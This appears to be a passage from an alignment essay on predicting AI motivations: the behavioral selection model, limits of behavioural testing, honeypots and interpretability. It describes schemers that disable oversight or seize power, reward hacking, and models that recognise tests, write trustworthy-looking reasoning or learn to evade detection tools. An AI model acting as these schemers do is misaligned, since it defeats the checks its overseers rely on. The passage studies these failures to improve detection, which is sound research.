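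A commenter objected that the choice of how to spread the probability hardly matters, because almost any choice gives friendly goals a tiny share unless someone deliberately builds in a preference for them. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction might produce one with legs. Yet evolution has produced many such animals, because it selects for legs in many environments. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that selects equally reliably for safe behaviour. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, though less when the count has little to do with how training works.

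Unlike the chord problem, the question about neural networks has a definite answer once the developers have chosen the starting distribution, the data and the training method. Running the process many times would show how often it produces each kind of behaviour on any chosen input. But a count of goals does not describe this process, and a count of low-loss parameters describes only part of it.

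### Different motivations behind the same training behaviour

Another approach begins with the behaviour that training rewards. In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris published a "behavioral selection model" for predicting AI motivations, which Mallen (2026), in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates. It asks which patterns of thinking inside a model would lead to actions that make training keep those same patterns. Mallen describes three main candidates:

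| Type | What it aims for | What might happen in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence over how the deployed model behaves | It finds creative new ways to get what it wants |
| Schemer | Long-term power for some other goal | It disables oversight or takes power from people |
| Kludge | A collection of narrower aims that happened to score well in training | It is unlikely to carry out highly unfamiliar strategies competently |

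If one behaviour scores highest in training, a model that wants reward, a model that wants power and a model that has merely learned habits will all behave that way. All three would also exploit a flaw in the scoring if they could, which researchers call reward hacking, so seeing a model do this doesn't show which type it is. Mallen argues that the distinction matters because only some of these motivations would lead a more capable model to seize new opportunities.

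Mallen's model identifies candidates that would share a preimage if their outputs were exactly equal, but selection based on training outputs cannot determine which of them will appear. Mallen also acknowledges that the model leaves out the effect of an AI system's own reflection, which might turn out to be the main source of its motivations. He expects those motivations to keep changing in deployment as AI systems gain better memory, communicate with one another and continue to learn. If learning continues, the parameters change, so even complete knowledge of the function at the end of training would not be enough to predict how the system behaves later.

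### The case for studying internal structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue more generally in their position paper that standard tests cannot give sufficient assurance that a widely used, generally intelligent system is safe. They reason that networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in different ways, and can then generalise differently. They argue that researchers need to understand how training data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs.

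The premise is right, but networks with different internal workings can still compute exactly the same function. Finding an internal difference between two networks is therefore only a reason to look for a difference in behaviour.

Their paper also uses the crossover between a simple solution and a more accurate one to explain how alignment might fail. It treats the simple solution as misaligned and the accurate one as aligned, because human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions that a simpler rule could ignore. This is a plausible assumption, but the theorem does not prove it. If the safe behaviour were the simpler one, the same formula would favour it when data was scarce. The two solutions also have different losses, so they do not share a preimage. The simple one would make slightly worse predictions even on familiar data, which enough testing could in principle reveal.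 A schemer whose training behaviour was identical to an aligned model's would be harder to detect.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the view that practical methods will be enough, since machine learning has advanced with little theory. They reply that engineers improved steam engines by trial and error, but as pressures and temperatures rose, accidents killed people and safety came to require thermodynamics.

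The fuller history in Hoogland (2025), *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives the answer mixed support. After a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. None of these measures required thermodynamics, which came decades later. Hoogland compares them with safety guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities in AI.

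The comparison with steam engines fails in a way that supports the case for theory. A pressure test is good evidence of how a boiler will perform at that pressure because being tested does not make the boiler behave better, but it might make a scheming model behave better. How far practical methods will suffice therefore depends partly on whether models can recognise tests and have a motive to pass them, which we cannot learn from the history of steam engines.

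The other opposing view is that a deep enough understanding is impossible, so people should concentrate on guardrails and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond that networks are not completely opaque, since sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large language models, and larger models might even be easier to interpret. They accept that the level of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but reply that difficulty doesn't make it unnecessary. That is logically fair, but it gives developers no reason to be confident in the meantime that their models are safe.

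### What other evidence can add

More testing can exclude many harmful functions, and a test with no failures can be used to estimate an upper limit on the model's failure rate. Suppose testers draw 30,000 inputs at random from the situations in which people will use a model and find no failures. They can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 such inputs. Over a billion uses, that still allows up to about 100,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way on test inputs as it does in real use. A model that recognised tests could pass all of them and still fail in real use, and adding more tests of the same kind would not fix this.

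Testers can try to defeat this by staging a fake opportunity to misbehave, called a honeypot. Hubinger expects honeypots to catch some early schemers but to stop working as models get better at recognising them. He also warns against training a model to behave well on the honeypots it has failed. This rules out every network that misbehaves in those situations, but the result could still be either an honest model or a more cautious schemer. He thinks the schemer is more likely, because it takes a smaller change.

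Looking inside the network can reveal differences that no test has triggered. Hoogland describes the purpose of interpretability as tracing a model's behaviour on new inputs to the structure that produces it, so that people can tell a deceptive model from an aligned one. The silent unit's output weight has no effect on the activations in training, so researchers can't find it by studying those activations, but they can see it immediately if they inspect the weights. In a large network, though, they have to work out what billions of weights would do on untested inputs.

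Hubinger suggests examining models early in training, before they are capable of deception and have any reason to hide it. He does not think reading a model's written reasoning is enough, since a scheming model could write whatever made it look trustworthy. Training a model until an interpretability tool no longer detects deception is risky, because the training might only teach the model to avoid detection.

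Experiments that change the training data can show what causes a behaviour. Hoogland argues that the data matters more than the architecture or the computing power, because one architecture can learn very different things from different datasets, and different architectures often learn similar representations from the same data. In his view, alignment methods are ordinary training methods applied to different data. But some of their effects may be shallow. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research showing that further training can easily undo safety training.

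A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained on game levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. An agent that goes right and one that seeks the coin can behave identically in the original levels and share a preimage, but the changed levels separate them. Countless strange policies still fit all the levels, yet training found the intended one, which is evidence of a helpful inductive bias in this case.

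Byrnes thought little could be learned about scheming from the result, because an agent this simple cannot scheme. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever the researchers put it, so moving the coin would not distinguish it from a model with the intended aims. The experiment worked because the researchers already knew which two explanations they wanted to tell apart and could build a level where the two led to different actions.
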